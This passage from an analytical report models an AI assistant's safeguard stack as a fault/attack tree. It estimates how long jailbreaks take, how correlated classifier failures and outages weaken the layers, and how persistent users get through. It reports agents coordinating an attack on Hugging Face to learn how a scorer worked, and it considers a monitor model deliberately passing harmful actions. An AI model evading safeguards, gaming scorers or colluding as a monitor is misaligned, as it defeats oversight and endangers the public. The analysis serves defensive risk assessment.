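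The second team matters because attackers differ so much. In *An Empirical Study of Automated Adversary Emulators*, Holm and Helgeson ran four programs that imitate attackers for a total of 1,700 hours on a test network. One program, Lore, compromised 97 percent of the machines on average, another compromised 7 percent, and a third compromised none. An organization that tested its defenses with only one of these programs could have judged them nearly perfect or nearly useless, depending on the program.

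Human teams may differ less, but an analyst who has tested only one team still can't tell whether a surprise came from a bad forecast or an unusual team. Suppose the first team passes the login check in 11 out of 20 attempts and the second in 1 out of 20. Replacing the forecast of 0.1 with the average of 0.3 would leave it too low for the first team and make it too high for the second. The analyst should give the login leaf one value for experts and another for amateurs, and test both on a third team whose skill he has judged in advance.

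## Building a hybrid tree for the safeguards of an AI assistant

Developers of AI assistants also use layered defenses, called a safeguard stack, to keep people from misusing the system and to keep the system itself from causing harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a safety-trained model with input filters, output filters and content monitors, but finds limited evidence of how well safeguards work across real uses.

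Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, describe a stack in enough detail to draw it as a tree. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for its setting. Theirs is for a hypothetical developer whose assistant could, without safeguards, help a novice cause large-scale harm. A novice has little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. The developer uses these safeguards:

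- Identity checks make it harder for a banned user to open another account.
- An input classifier, a separate model, reads every request and rejects harmful ones.
- Refusal training teaches the assistant itself to turn down harmful requests.
- An output classifier reads each request together with the answer and blocks harmful answers.
- Account bans follow repeated suspicious requests, after a suspension and a warning. A person reviews the worst cases and reports them to the authorities.
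- Patching retrains the assistant and the classifiers every 24 hours on newly found jailbreaks, which are ways of getting answers that the safeguards should prevent. The developer learns of jailbreaks from the output classifier, from the internet, and from people it pays to report them.

### Drawing the tree

*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) is a precedent for such a tree. It uses attack-defense trees to trace attacks through whole systems built around a language model, and combines the exploitability scores of the steps.

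The top event here is that a user gets enough help from the assistant to finish a harmful project. A single harmful answer would be too narrow, because Clymer and colleagues are concerned with projects that take more than two weeks and many requests. To finish, the user needs an account, harmful answers, and access that lasts until he has enough of them:

- The user gets enough help to finish the project (AND gate)
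  - K: He passes the identity check
  - He gets harmful answers (AND gate)
    - I: The input classifier lets his requests through
    - R: The assistant answers instead of refusing
    - O: The output classifier lets the answers through
  - He keeps his access for long enough (AND gate)
    - B: Bans do not stop him
    - L: The developer's logs do not reveal the jailbreak in time
    - N: Nobody else reports it in time

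The next step is to sort the leaves:

| Leaf | Type | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| K: identity check | Chosen | He decides what details to give |
| I: input classifier | Mixed | He chooses the wording, but the classifier can also be down |
| R: refusal training | Chosen | He chooses the wording |
| O: output classifier | Mixed | He can influence the answer's wording, but the classifier can also be down |
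| B: bans | Mixed | He can be careful, but a fault can also keep incidents out of the log |
| L: logs | Mixed | As for bans |
| N: outside reports | Mixed | Other people find jailbreaks by chance, but he can keep his own secret |

None of the leaves is purely random. Random events appear when the analyst splits a mixed leaf into its parts, such as a classifier outage and a request worded to get past a working classifier.

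The only route through this tree has seven leaves, but the defense is shallower than it looks, because bans and log-based patching depend on the classifiers flagging something. If a request gets past both classifiers, there is no incident to log, so B and L are almost certain. These two layers help mostly earlier, while the user is still looking for a jailbreak and his failed attempts leave a record.

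### Common causes in the stack

The analyst next looks for single conditions that could defeat several layers. Clymer and colleagues say that patching adds the same examples to the training data of the assistant and the classifiers. They do not say whether these models share a base model, the general model from which a developer makes more specialized ones, or whether the accounts depend on one billing service. The table is based on the assumption that both are true.

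| Common cause | Layers it can weaken | Type |
|---|---|---|
| One base model | Both classifiers, refusal training | Mixed |
| The same training data | Both classifiers, refusal training | Mixed |
| One team's blind spots | Any layer the team designs or tests | Mixed |
| One logging service | Bans, log-based patching | Random, unless a user can disrupt it |
| One billing service that links accounts to people | Identity checks, bans | Random, unless a user can disrupt it |

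The first three are mixed because they arise by accident, but a user can search for the weaknesses they leave.

Let W be a weakness that the assistant and both classifiers share, and G a fault in the logging service. W does the work of I, R and O together, and G does the work of B and L. The top event is then

K · N · (I·R·O + W) · (B·L + G)

Multiplying out gives four minimal cut sets. The longest still has seven leaves, but the shortest is K·N·W·G, with only four.

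There is good evidence that related models make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models on standard tests. When two models were both wrong, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they had the same developer, the same base architecture or a similar size.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often safeguards miss the same actions when they check what AI agents are about to do, such as deleting a database. Of 1,119 proposed actions, 560 should have been blocked. Two AI judges each missed 10.5 percent of these, and 5.2 percent were missed by both, compared with the 1.1 percent expected if their misses had been independent. A layer of fixed rules missed 13.4 percent on its own, but only 1.3 percent were missed by both the rules and one of the judges, close to the 1.4 percent expected from independence.

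A formula in Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, turns such results into a value for the tree. For two layers with pass probabilities p₁ and p₂ and a correlation of ρ between their failures,

P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The two judges' results imply a correlation ρ of about 0.43. Two classifiers with the same correlation and pass probabilities of 0.1 would fail together with probability 0.049, compared with 0.01 if they were independent.

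That figure is only a rough guide, because nobody in Yang's study was adapting requests to get past the judges. The results also don't show that a shared base model causes the dependence. Some cases are harder for every judge, and Yang estimates that this accounts for 32 to 62 percent of the dependence, depending on the measure of difficulty.

Alotaibi and Ahmed found the same problem with seven safeguards around two fairly small open models. Whenever their data were good enough for a comparison, combining the separately measured pass rates gave a lower pass rate than they measured by attacking the whole stack. But no pair of safeguards was clearly more correlated than two runs of the same attack on a model with no safeguards. The analyst should therefore include the dependence in the tree without claiming to know its source.

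A team's blind spots are harder to measure. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* attributes the shared errors in Knight and Leveson's experiment to people with similar training making similar mistakes on the same hard parts of the problem. It also cites a repeat of the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents, which again found substantial shared failures. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) recommends keeping safeguard testers separate from the builders. Clymer and colleagues also withhold the test requests from the safeguard developers.

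Common causes also affect which layer is worth adding. Dung and Mai argue that research should often favor a technique with different weaknesses over a more reliable one that shares the weaknesses of existing techniques. Yang's results support this. Extra rules for cloud systems cut the rule layer's own miss rate by a fifth, but caught nothing that a stack of three judges had missed. A list of 50 patterns missed 86 percent of the bad actions by itself, but caught a few that three judges had missed.

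### Measuring effort

Clymer and colleagues do not give each layer a pass probability. They estimate how much time the whole stack costs a user and how many users would spend that much. Their model has three main parts:

- A safeguard evasion cost curve gives the number of harmful requests a tester gets answered after spending a given time on evading the safeguards.
- A time-cost curve gives the probability that a novice completes the harmful project after working on it for a given time.
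- A "willingness to pay" distribution gives the share of people who would persist for a given time.

To obtain the first curve, experts write a set of requests that represents the project. Hired testers and members of the public then try to get the assistant to answer them. The developer grades each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the assistant would be without safeguards. Hired testers receive a bonus for doing well and hold no shares in the company, since a shareholder might prefer the product to pass. They may take the easiest requests first, which gives them an advantage over someone who needs the answers in a particular order. The developer combines and extrapolates the testers' curves.

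One equation connects this curve to the harmful project:

P_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = P_unprotected(r/Q)

Here r is the number of requests, Q is the number a novice would make per week without safeguards, and E(r) is the time he loses to evading them. Suppose he needs 30 answers and can use 10 a week. Without safeguards, the project takes 3 weeks. If evasion takes 7 weeks, his chance of success after 10 weeks is the same as it would have been after 3 weeks without safeguards.

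The expected damage per year is then

risk = a · D · ∫ P(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of people who try each year, D is the average damage per success, and f(t) is the distribution of how long they persist. The integral is the average probability of success. The assistant's contribution, which Clymer and colleagues call uplift, is the risk with the safeguarded assistant minus the risk with no assistant at all. (Their printed formula for the second risk uses the success curve for an unprotected assistant. This must be a slip, because the uplift could then never be positive.)

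Shah and colleagues say that testers can already measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, but that relating this to overall risk needs more research. The model is an attempt to make that connection. Its authors call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and admit that some of its assumptions are false, though they think a developer can make every assumption conservative. For example, the model treats people's attempts as independent. That fails if one person publishes a jailbreak, because everyone else's evasion time then falls too.

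The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has drafted a simpler measure of effort. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, it rates from 0 to 3 how easy a jailbreak is to discover and how easy it is to deploy. Ratings take less work than curves, but an analyst can't use them to calculate how many people would give up.

The effort needed to get past safeguards can vary widely, as recent tests show. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold rise in the expert time needed for one kind of misuse between two models released six months apart, although the institute's testers got past every system. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), two of four leading models withstood the attacks and the other two were broken for under $300 each.

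### Adding the time that bans cost

Clymer and colleagues test account bans separately from the main evaluation, because repeatedly banning testers would leave them less time to look for jailbreaks and make the results more erratic. In the main evaluation, testers keep their accounts, but the developer tells them when they would have been banned and adds a time penalty, so they still have a reason to avoid bans.

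A second team finds out how large the penalty should be by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks. Experts then adjust the team's result to account for illegal methods that the testers cannot use. The developer has to repeat this evaluation only when the identity checks change.

Suppose the testers in the main evaluation spend 4 weeks finding ways to get the 30 answers and would have lost six accounts to bans. If the second team needs half a week to replace an account, the bans add 3 weeks, and the total evasion time is 7 weeks. This sum assumes that the user makes no other progress while he replaces an account. If he can work on the project in the meantime, the real delay is shorter and the estimate overstates the strength of the safeguards.

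The patching schedule also needs to change for the evaluation. A tester who finds a jailbreak could rush through the whole set of requests before the next daily update, whereas Clymer and colleagues assume that a real user benefits from only a few answers a day. The developer therefore patches after every three successful requests or 24 hours, whichever comes first. If testers find jailbreaks too rarely for this to reveal much, the developer can give several testers variations of one jailbreak and see how long each keeps working.

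### How many people would persist

In an invented example that combines the parts of the model, 100 people begin the harmful project each year. Each of them can finish it if and only if they persist long enough.

| Longest time they will spend | People | Can finish in 3 weeks (no safeguards) | Can finish in 10 weeks (safeguards) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| 12 weeks | 30 | 30 | 30 |
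| 52 weeks | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 40 |

The safeguards reduce the number of people able to finish the project from 100 to 40. If the project takes 20 weeks without AI, the ten most persistent of those 40 could finish it anyway. In that case, the assistant enables 90 more people to finish when it has no safeguards and 30 more when it does.

Suppose an analyst instead gives the two classifiers and refusal training a pass probability of 0.1 each and multiplies the three. The result is 0.001, so if each of the 100 people made one try, an average of 0.1 people a year would get through. The persistence calculation gives an average 400 times as high.

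Treating the layers as independent explains only part of this gap. If the classifiers were as closely related as Yang's two judges, the average would rise from 0.1 to about 0.5 people. If all three layers always failed together, it would be 10, which is still far below 40.

The rest of the difference comes from repetition, because the product covers only one try. At 0.001 per try, a user needs an average of 1,000 independent tries to find a jailbreak. At ten minutes each, that takes 167 hours, or about four weeks of full-time work, which matches the 4 weeks in the main evaluation if the jailbreak then lasts long enough to get all 30 answers. The same stack can therefore stop 999 tries out of 1,000 and still leave 40 people able to finish. The layers mainly delay someone who keeps trying, so their value depends on how many people give up before they succeed.

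A fourth independent layer with a pass probability of 0.1 would make the search ten times as long, about 42 weeks. At most the ten most persistent people would spend that long, and they could finish sooner without the assistant. Extra layers can therefore be very valuable under either calculation, but under the persistence calculation a small improvement may achieve nothing. Raising the total from 10 weeks to 11 would stop nobody, while raising it to 13 would stop 30 people. Real persistence would vary more smoothly than these three groups, so the number of people stopped would change less abruptly.

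Averages can be misleading here too. Suppose half the people in each group can evade the safeguards immediately and the other half need 14 weeks. The mean is still 7 weeks, but 55 people can now finish, including 50 who need only 3 weeks and 5 who are willing to spend 17. Clymer and colleagues therefore make evasion time a distribution instead of a single number.

### Adding a classifier outage

The safety case includes a claim that the safeguards will stay in place. In support, Clymer and colleagues cite the developer's commitments and say that no outsider seems likely to be both motivated and able to remove the safeguards. This covers deliberate removal but not accidental removal, which the tree can include as a random leaf.

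Suppose a fault takes both classifiers offline for one day a year on average, and requests go through unchecked in the meantime. This rate is invented, like the persistence figures. The outage is a single leaf with two parents, one for each classifier. Multiplying as before gives

0.1 × (1/365 + 364/365 × 0.1 × 0.1) ≈ 0.0013

The average rises from 0.1 people a year to 0.13.

In the persistence calculation, the outage leaves a user with only refusal training to get past. His chance of success is 0.1 per try, so he needs about ten tries, which take less than two hours, and he can then collect all 30 answers the same day. The 40 people who could already finish would only finish sooner. The 60 who would give up after four weeks need three of those weeks for the project, so the outage helps them only if it happens in their first week. The probability of that is 1 − e^(−1/52) ≈ 0.019, which adds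 about one person, for a total of 41.

That treats the outage as purely random. But someone who will spend only four weeks working on a project may be willing to wait much longer to start it, like the thief who waited for the records store's export filter to fail. If the 60 people check the assistant briefly every day for a year without losing their accounts, each finds an outage with probability 1 − e^(−1) ≈ 0.63. About 38 more people could then finish, for a total of 78.

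The safety case's own model would leave out these people, who wait without effort and stock up on answers when they get the chance. It measures the time someone invests in a project and assumes that he can use only a fixed number of answers per day. Rejecting every request during an outage, the same remedy as for the export filter, would return the total to 40, but users would lose one day of service a year.

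Clymer and colleagues simulate a more lasting failure, in which a jailbreak that works for every request suddenly appears and the assistant behaves as if it had no safeguards. People who are partway through a project then continue at the faster rate. In their example, the risk takes three months to exceed the developer's limit, so the developer would act in time if it kept a promise to fix the problem or restrict access within one month.

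The same promise would be too slow for the invented project. Someone who started the day the jailbreak appeared could finish in three weeks, before the developer's month was up. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that one month is an arbitrary choice, and they leave harms that take only a few days as an open problem.

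## Whether hybrid trees suit AI safeguards

A developer who drew the assistant's tree for a real system would have measurements for some leaves and guesses for others. This would make the final number unreliable, so the main reason to draw the tree is what the developer can learn without trusting that number.

### What a tree is good for

A tree makes it easier to see where layers depend on one another. For the assistant, a shared base model and a shared logging service reduce the shortest route from seven leaves to four. The developer can act on this without knowing any pass probabilities, for instance by building one classifier on a different base model.

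The outline also lets a reviewer notice omissions that a single score for the whole stack would hide. For example, none of the seven leaves covers a thief who copies the model and runs it on his own computers without safeguards.

The developer can also work out what to measure next. In the effort model, 40 people could each finish the harmful project in 10 weeks, including 7 weeks of evading the safeguards. The number would still be 40 if evasion took anywhere from 2 to 8 weeks. But if the 30 people who are assumed to spend up to 12 weeks would give up after 9, only 10 people could finish. Better data on persistence would therefore be more useful than a more exact evasion time. Jackson and colleagues likewise think building a risk model is useful before anyone quantifies it, because it reveals assumptions, gaps in the evidence and bottlenecks.

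Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) reached a similar view in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* after trying to quantify their confidence in a safety argument. They examined a small part of an argument that an AI system could not help with cyberattacks. This part had seven components, all of which had to hold. They needed 99.3 percent confidence in each component to have 95 percent confidence in the conclusion, since 0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95. They doubt that anyone could justify such high values, especially for judgments about the future, but found that trying improved the argument.

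The result assumes that the seven doubts are independent. If all seven came from the same source, 95 percent confidence in each would be enough. This assumption therefore makes a safety argument look weaker than it may be, although it makes a stack of safeguards look stronger.

### Objections from a workshop of 22 experts

Jackson and colleagues brought together 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modeling and governance, and combined their views with a literature review. They found no consensus on whether fault trees, event trees, Bayesian networks or some other structure best suits each kind of AI risk. If two groups model the same scenario with different structures, their results are hard to compare.

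One of their objections is that nobody can list an AI system's failure modes in advance. Engineers can specify most of the ways a reactor fails, but a general-purpose assistant does many kinds of work in settings its developer never sees. Several participants suspected that current risk models therefore give only a lower bound on the risk. Developers may not even list the misuse they could foresee. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) says that most organizations do not work through misuse scenarios systematically.

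Another objection is that an AI system's capabilities tend to rise together. A model that is better at writing malicious software is probably also better at hiding it. Suppose an attack has three steps that each succeed with probability 0.2, so the whole attack succeeds with probability 0.008. A new model doubles all three probabilities, but the analyst has a new test result for only one step. Updating that step alone gives 0.016 for the whole attack, but the true probability is 0.064.

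Modeling these relationships takes a lot of data. Five quantities have 10 pairs that could be correlated, the assistant's seven leaves have 21, and ten quantities have 45. Most current models assume independence. Jackson and colleagues warn that adding poorly known correlations can create more uncertainty than it removes, which they see as a reason to keep models small.

A tree also describes a single moment, while attackers and defenders keep responding to each other. Analysts could add time and responses, but this would require many more estimates. They could also keep the model simple and revise it often. The participants generally favored revising a model when something important changes, such as the release of a much more capable system, and not only on fixed dates. They also worried that the field has too few people and too little money to keep up.

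These objections are expert opinions, not experimental results, and most apply to any attempt to quantify AI risk. An analyst who can't list the failure modes for a fault tree can't list them for a Bayesian network either. The objections are good reasons to distrust the total, but they aren't reasons to prefer another kind of diagram.

### When the AI system makes the choices

So far, the assistant has been a layer that a user tries to get past, but an AI system can also take harmful actions that no user asked for. Investigators from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that hundreds of OpenAI's agents coordinated an attack on the company Hugging Face in July, apparently to learn how an automated scorer worked.

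If the assistant itself is the source of the harm, much of the safeguard stack is irrelevant. Identity checks and bans apply to users, and the input classifier may have no harmful request to detect. Refusal training is not a separate layer, because the assistant has already failed to restrain itself. The remaining safeguards are the output classifier, outside reports, and logs that depend on what that classifier flags.

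Unlike a pump failure, the assistant's behavior is hard to represent as a random event. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) argues that an advanced AI system can discover and exploit failure modes its designers did not know about. The paper compares modeling such a system to modeling a control system that could rewrite its own logic during operation. The comparison overstates the problem for an assistant whose model stays fixed between updates, but even a fixed model can behave differently when its instructions, tools or surroundings change. A failure rate from one setting may therefore be wrong in another.

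An outside attacker is not a good model for an AI system either. An attack tree starts from the attacker's goal, but the developer may not know the system's goal, and harm to others may be only a means to it. Money and fear of arrest limit a human attacker but have no clear equivalent for an AI system. The system is also already inside some of the defenses, and one of the layers may be a copy of the same model.

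Suppose a developer uses two copies of one model to check an AI agent's actions. Each copy misses 5 percent of harmful actions. If the misses are independent, both copies miss an action with probability 0.0025. Now suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the model would deliberately let the agent's harmful actions through. The probability becomes

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05² ≈ 0.0125

A third copy would lower it only to 0.0101. The calculation is the same as for a common cause, but the analyst has no maintenance log to estimate the 1 percent from. Ordinary tests may not help, because a model that detects a test can behave well until the test ends. Jackson and colleagues list such evaluation awareness among the problems with test data.

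The safest way to put such a component in a tree is to calculate the result twice, first with its measured miss rate and then with a pass probability of 1, which assumes that it lets through whatever it can. If the stack is acceptable only in the first calculation, the developer is relying on the component's good intentions and should add a layer that doesn't depend on them.

For some events, the developer may not want to rely on a probability. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* for guarantees against categorically unacceptable events and probability estimates for other events. The developer could, for example, give an agent no means of changing its own logs, instead of estimating how often it would try.

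### Other methods for the same stack

A **Bayesian network** is a diagram of variables, each with a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that directly influence it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), by Krystal Jackson and five co-authors, recommends these networks for AI risk, mainly because they combine different kinds of evidence and can be updated as more arrives.

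For the assistant, a variable for a weakness in the shared base model could influence both classifiers. Suppose the weakness exists with probability 0.1. A certain type of jailbreak passes each classifier with probability 0.5 if it does and 0.05 if it doesn't. Before any test, the jailbreak passes the output classifier with probability 0.095. If testers then find that it passes the input classifier, the probability of the weakness rises to

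0.1 × 0.5 / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 0.53

The probability for the output classifier rises to 0.29. A tree can include the shared weakness as a leaf, but its gates provide no rule for revising one layer's value after testing another.

This flexibility requires more estimates. A variable with seven influences that can each be true or false needs 128 probabilities, while an AND gate with seven inputs needs no extra ones. A standard network also can't contain loops, such as users adapting to a patch and the developer responding with another. *Toward Risk Thresholds* acknowledges that keeping a network up to date takes dedicated research.

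The paper also recommends these networks because they don't need a history of catastrophes, but neither do fault trees. The *Reactor Safety Study* used fault trees to estimate the probability of core melts before any commercial plant had suffered one. A Bayesian network also doesn't predict what an attacker will choose, so the analyst has to supply a probability for the choice or turn the network into an influence diagram by adding a decision.

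Wisakanto and colleagues propose a method of probabilistic risk assessment for AI that covers much more than one top event. Assessors go through a list of an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge, its access and the parts of society it could affect, and ask how each could lead to harm, through either competence or incompetence. For the assistant, they could identify bad medical advice as well as deliberate misuse.

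The assessors assign each scenario to a severity band and a likelihood band. Broad bands avoid false precision, but they don't help much in comparing similar safeguards. If a band runs from 0.001 to 0.01, a classifier that halves a risk of 0.008 leaves it in the same band. Wisakanto and colleagues provide a spreadsheet with versions ranging from a shallow review to a deep one, though it was still an early version in initial user testing when they described it. Their method can include fault trees, so a developer could use it to decide which top events are worth modeling with one.

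**System-theoretic process analysis** (STPA) is a method for finding unsafe interactions, including those in which no part has failed. The analyst maps who or what controls each process and what feedback each controller receives. The analyst then considers four possibilities for every control action: it does not happen, it happens but causes harm, it happens at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it lasts for the wrong length of time.

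Account bans show what a hybrid tree can add. A ban may never come, may come after the user has all the answers he wanted, or may end too soon. It may also be imposed on a member of the public who was testing the assistant and would have reported a jailbreak. In that case the ban works as designed but weakens another layer, outside reports. An analyst who looked only for ways past each layer could easily miss this effect.

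Mylius (2025) argues in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* that STPA can find causes that unstructured discussions miss. He cites a pilot at Google in which only two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in a service. Finding those defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents, although important defects are easier to recognize after incidents than before. STPA gives no probabilities, so it can produce a long list of problems without showing which matter most.

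**Direct testing** of the whole stack measures the combined effect of the layers, so no one has to estimate how they depend on one another. It is the best check on a tree's AND gates. But testers need weeks, and the result covers only the methods they tried. If the developer patches the stack every 24 hours, the result also describes a version no longer in use. *Toward Risk Thresholds* adds that evaluations usually establish only a lower bound on what a model can do. Developers should test the stack directly whenever they can, and use a tree or STPA to decide what the testers should try.

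### Validating a model of events that have not happened

Insurers can compare a flood model with flood records, but no such record exists for the catastrophes that AI risk models describe. Jackson and colleagues point out that waiting for one would defeat the models' purpose. The workshop identified some partial checks but did not resolve the problem.

One option is to test a single part of the model in a randomized trial. Researchers could give half of a group of novice hackers access to an AI system, set the whole group the same task, and compare the success rates with the model's estimate for that step. Like any test of individual leaves, this would not show that the model combines the steps correctly. As more attackers use AI, it will also become harder to estimate what they could do without it.

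Analysts can also compare several models. Jackson and colleagues suggest that agreement among models on how the options rank may matter more for a decision than an accurate total. The two calculations for the assistant's stack differ by a factor of 400, but both favor adding a fourth independent layer. Agreement is weaker evidence if the models share an assumption, and both of these calculations leave out the stolen copy of the AI model.

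*Toward Risk Thresholds* proposes adapting seven validity tests from earlier work on Bayesian networks. They include checks of whether important variables are missing, whether the results agree with those of attack exercises, and whether the model would have predicted later incidents from earlier data. The last check is the most demanding, because a model can pass the others and still predict badly.

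### What regulators and developers use

The European Union's AI Act places obligations on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models. A voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission released in July 2025, gives them a way to comply. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, providers who follow the Code must include general information (such as forecasts), model tests, risk modeling and risk estimation in their risk analysis. The analysis must cover at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

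The Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) often expects providers to use at least the "state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. But The Future Society's *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that neither the Act nor the Code explains what makes a practice state of the art, who must help decide, or how to settle competing claims. A developer could therefore offer a hybrid tree as its risk model but could not assume that a regulator would accept it.

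American state laws also do not specify a method for assessing risk. California's SB 53 requires developers to assess catastrophic risks and publish the assessments. It defines these as risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to disclose safety frameworks and report critical incidents. Jackson and colleagues conclude that regulators increasingly ask for risk assessment without settling how to do it.

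Developers mostly rely on capability thresholds, which call for stronger safeguards once a model can do certain things. *Toward Risk Thresholds* surveyed their cyber thresholds in January 2026 and found that they generally lack explicit probabilities and often use vague terms such as "meaningful increase". In 2025, Mylius found that the companies mentioned workshops and discussions with experts but described no systematic way of identifying hazards.

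A few thresholds do contain numbers, and an attack tree can calculate some of the quantities they use. The AI company Magic set its threshold at a tenfold reduction in the cost of an attack. Meta's includes finding vulnerabilities that would take human experts a month or more. A tree can help an analyst apply a cost threshold like Magic's, because making one step ten times cheaper rarely makes the whole attack ten times cheaper. If an AI system cut the cost of getting past the records store's login check from $10,000 to $1,000, route A would still cost $26,000 instead of $35,000.

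Publishing such a tree in full could help attackers by showing them which route requires the fewest resources. Workshop participants favored giving detailed models to trusted technical bodies and higher-level results to the public. They also advised against letting one organization both audit a developer and provide services to it.

### Which decisions a tree can support

Jackson and colleagues argue that different decisions need different models and different standards of evidence. An estimate that is probably too low can still help a developer choose between safeguards, but a decision about whether the total risk is acceptable needs an upper bound. For the assistant's tree, this leads to the following division:

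| Decision | Can the tree support it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which layers to separate | Yes | The answer depends mainly on the tree's structure |
| What to measure next | Yes | The analyst can vary each value within its plausible range |
| Which of two similar stacks to choose | Often | Many errors affect both, but users may respond differently to each |
| Whether to reject a stack | Sometimes | The known routes alone may exceed the limit |
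| Whether the stack is safe enough to release | Not alone | Important routes may be missing |
| How many incidents to expect next year | No | The number of attempts is uncertain and there are no outcomes to check against |
| Whether the assistant has harmful aims | No | The tree needs this as an input |

Rejecting a stack takes less evidence than approving one because adding a route to a tree can't make the top event less likely. Suppose the developer will accept at most 20 people a year able to finish the harmful project. The persistence calculation gives 40. If the values behind that figure are sound, the developer can reject the stack without searching for more routes. If the limit were 50, the developer couldn't approve the stack on that figure alone, because people using a stolen copy of the model could take the total over the limit.

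The tree can't determine what level of risk is intolerable. *Toward Risk Thresholds* describes that choice as a question for society, not for statistics, and notes that the people exposed to AI-enabled attacks often have little influence over it.
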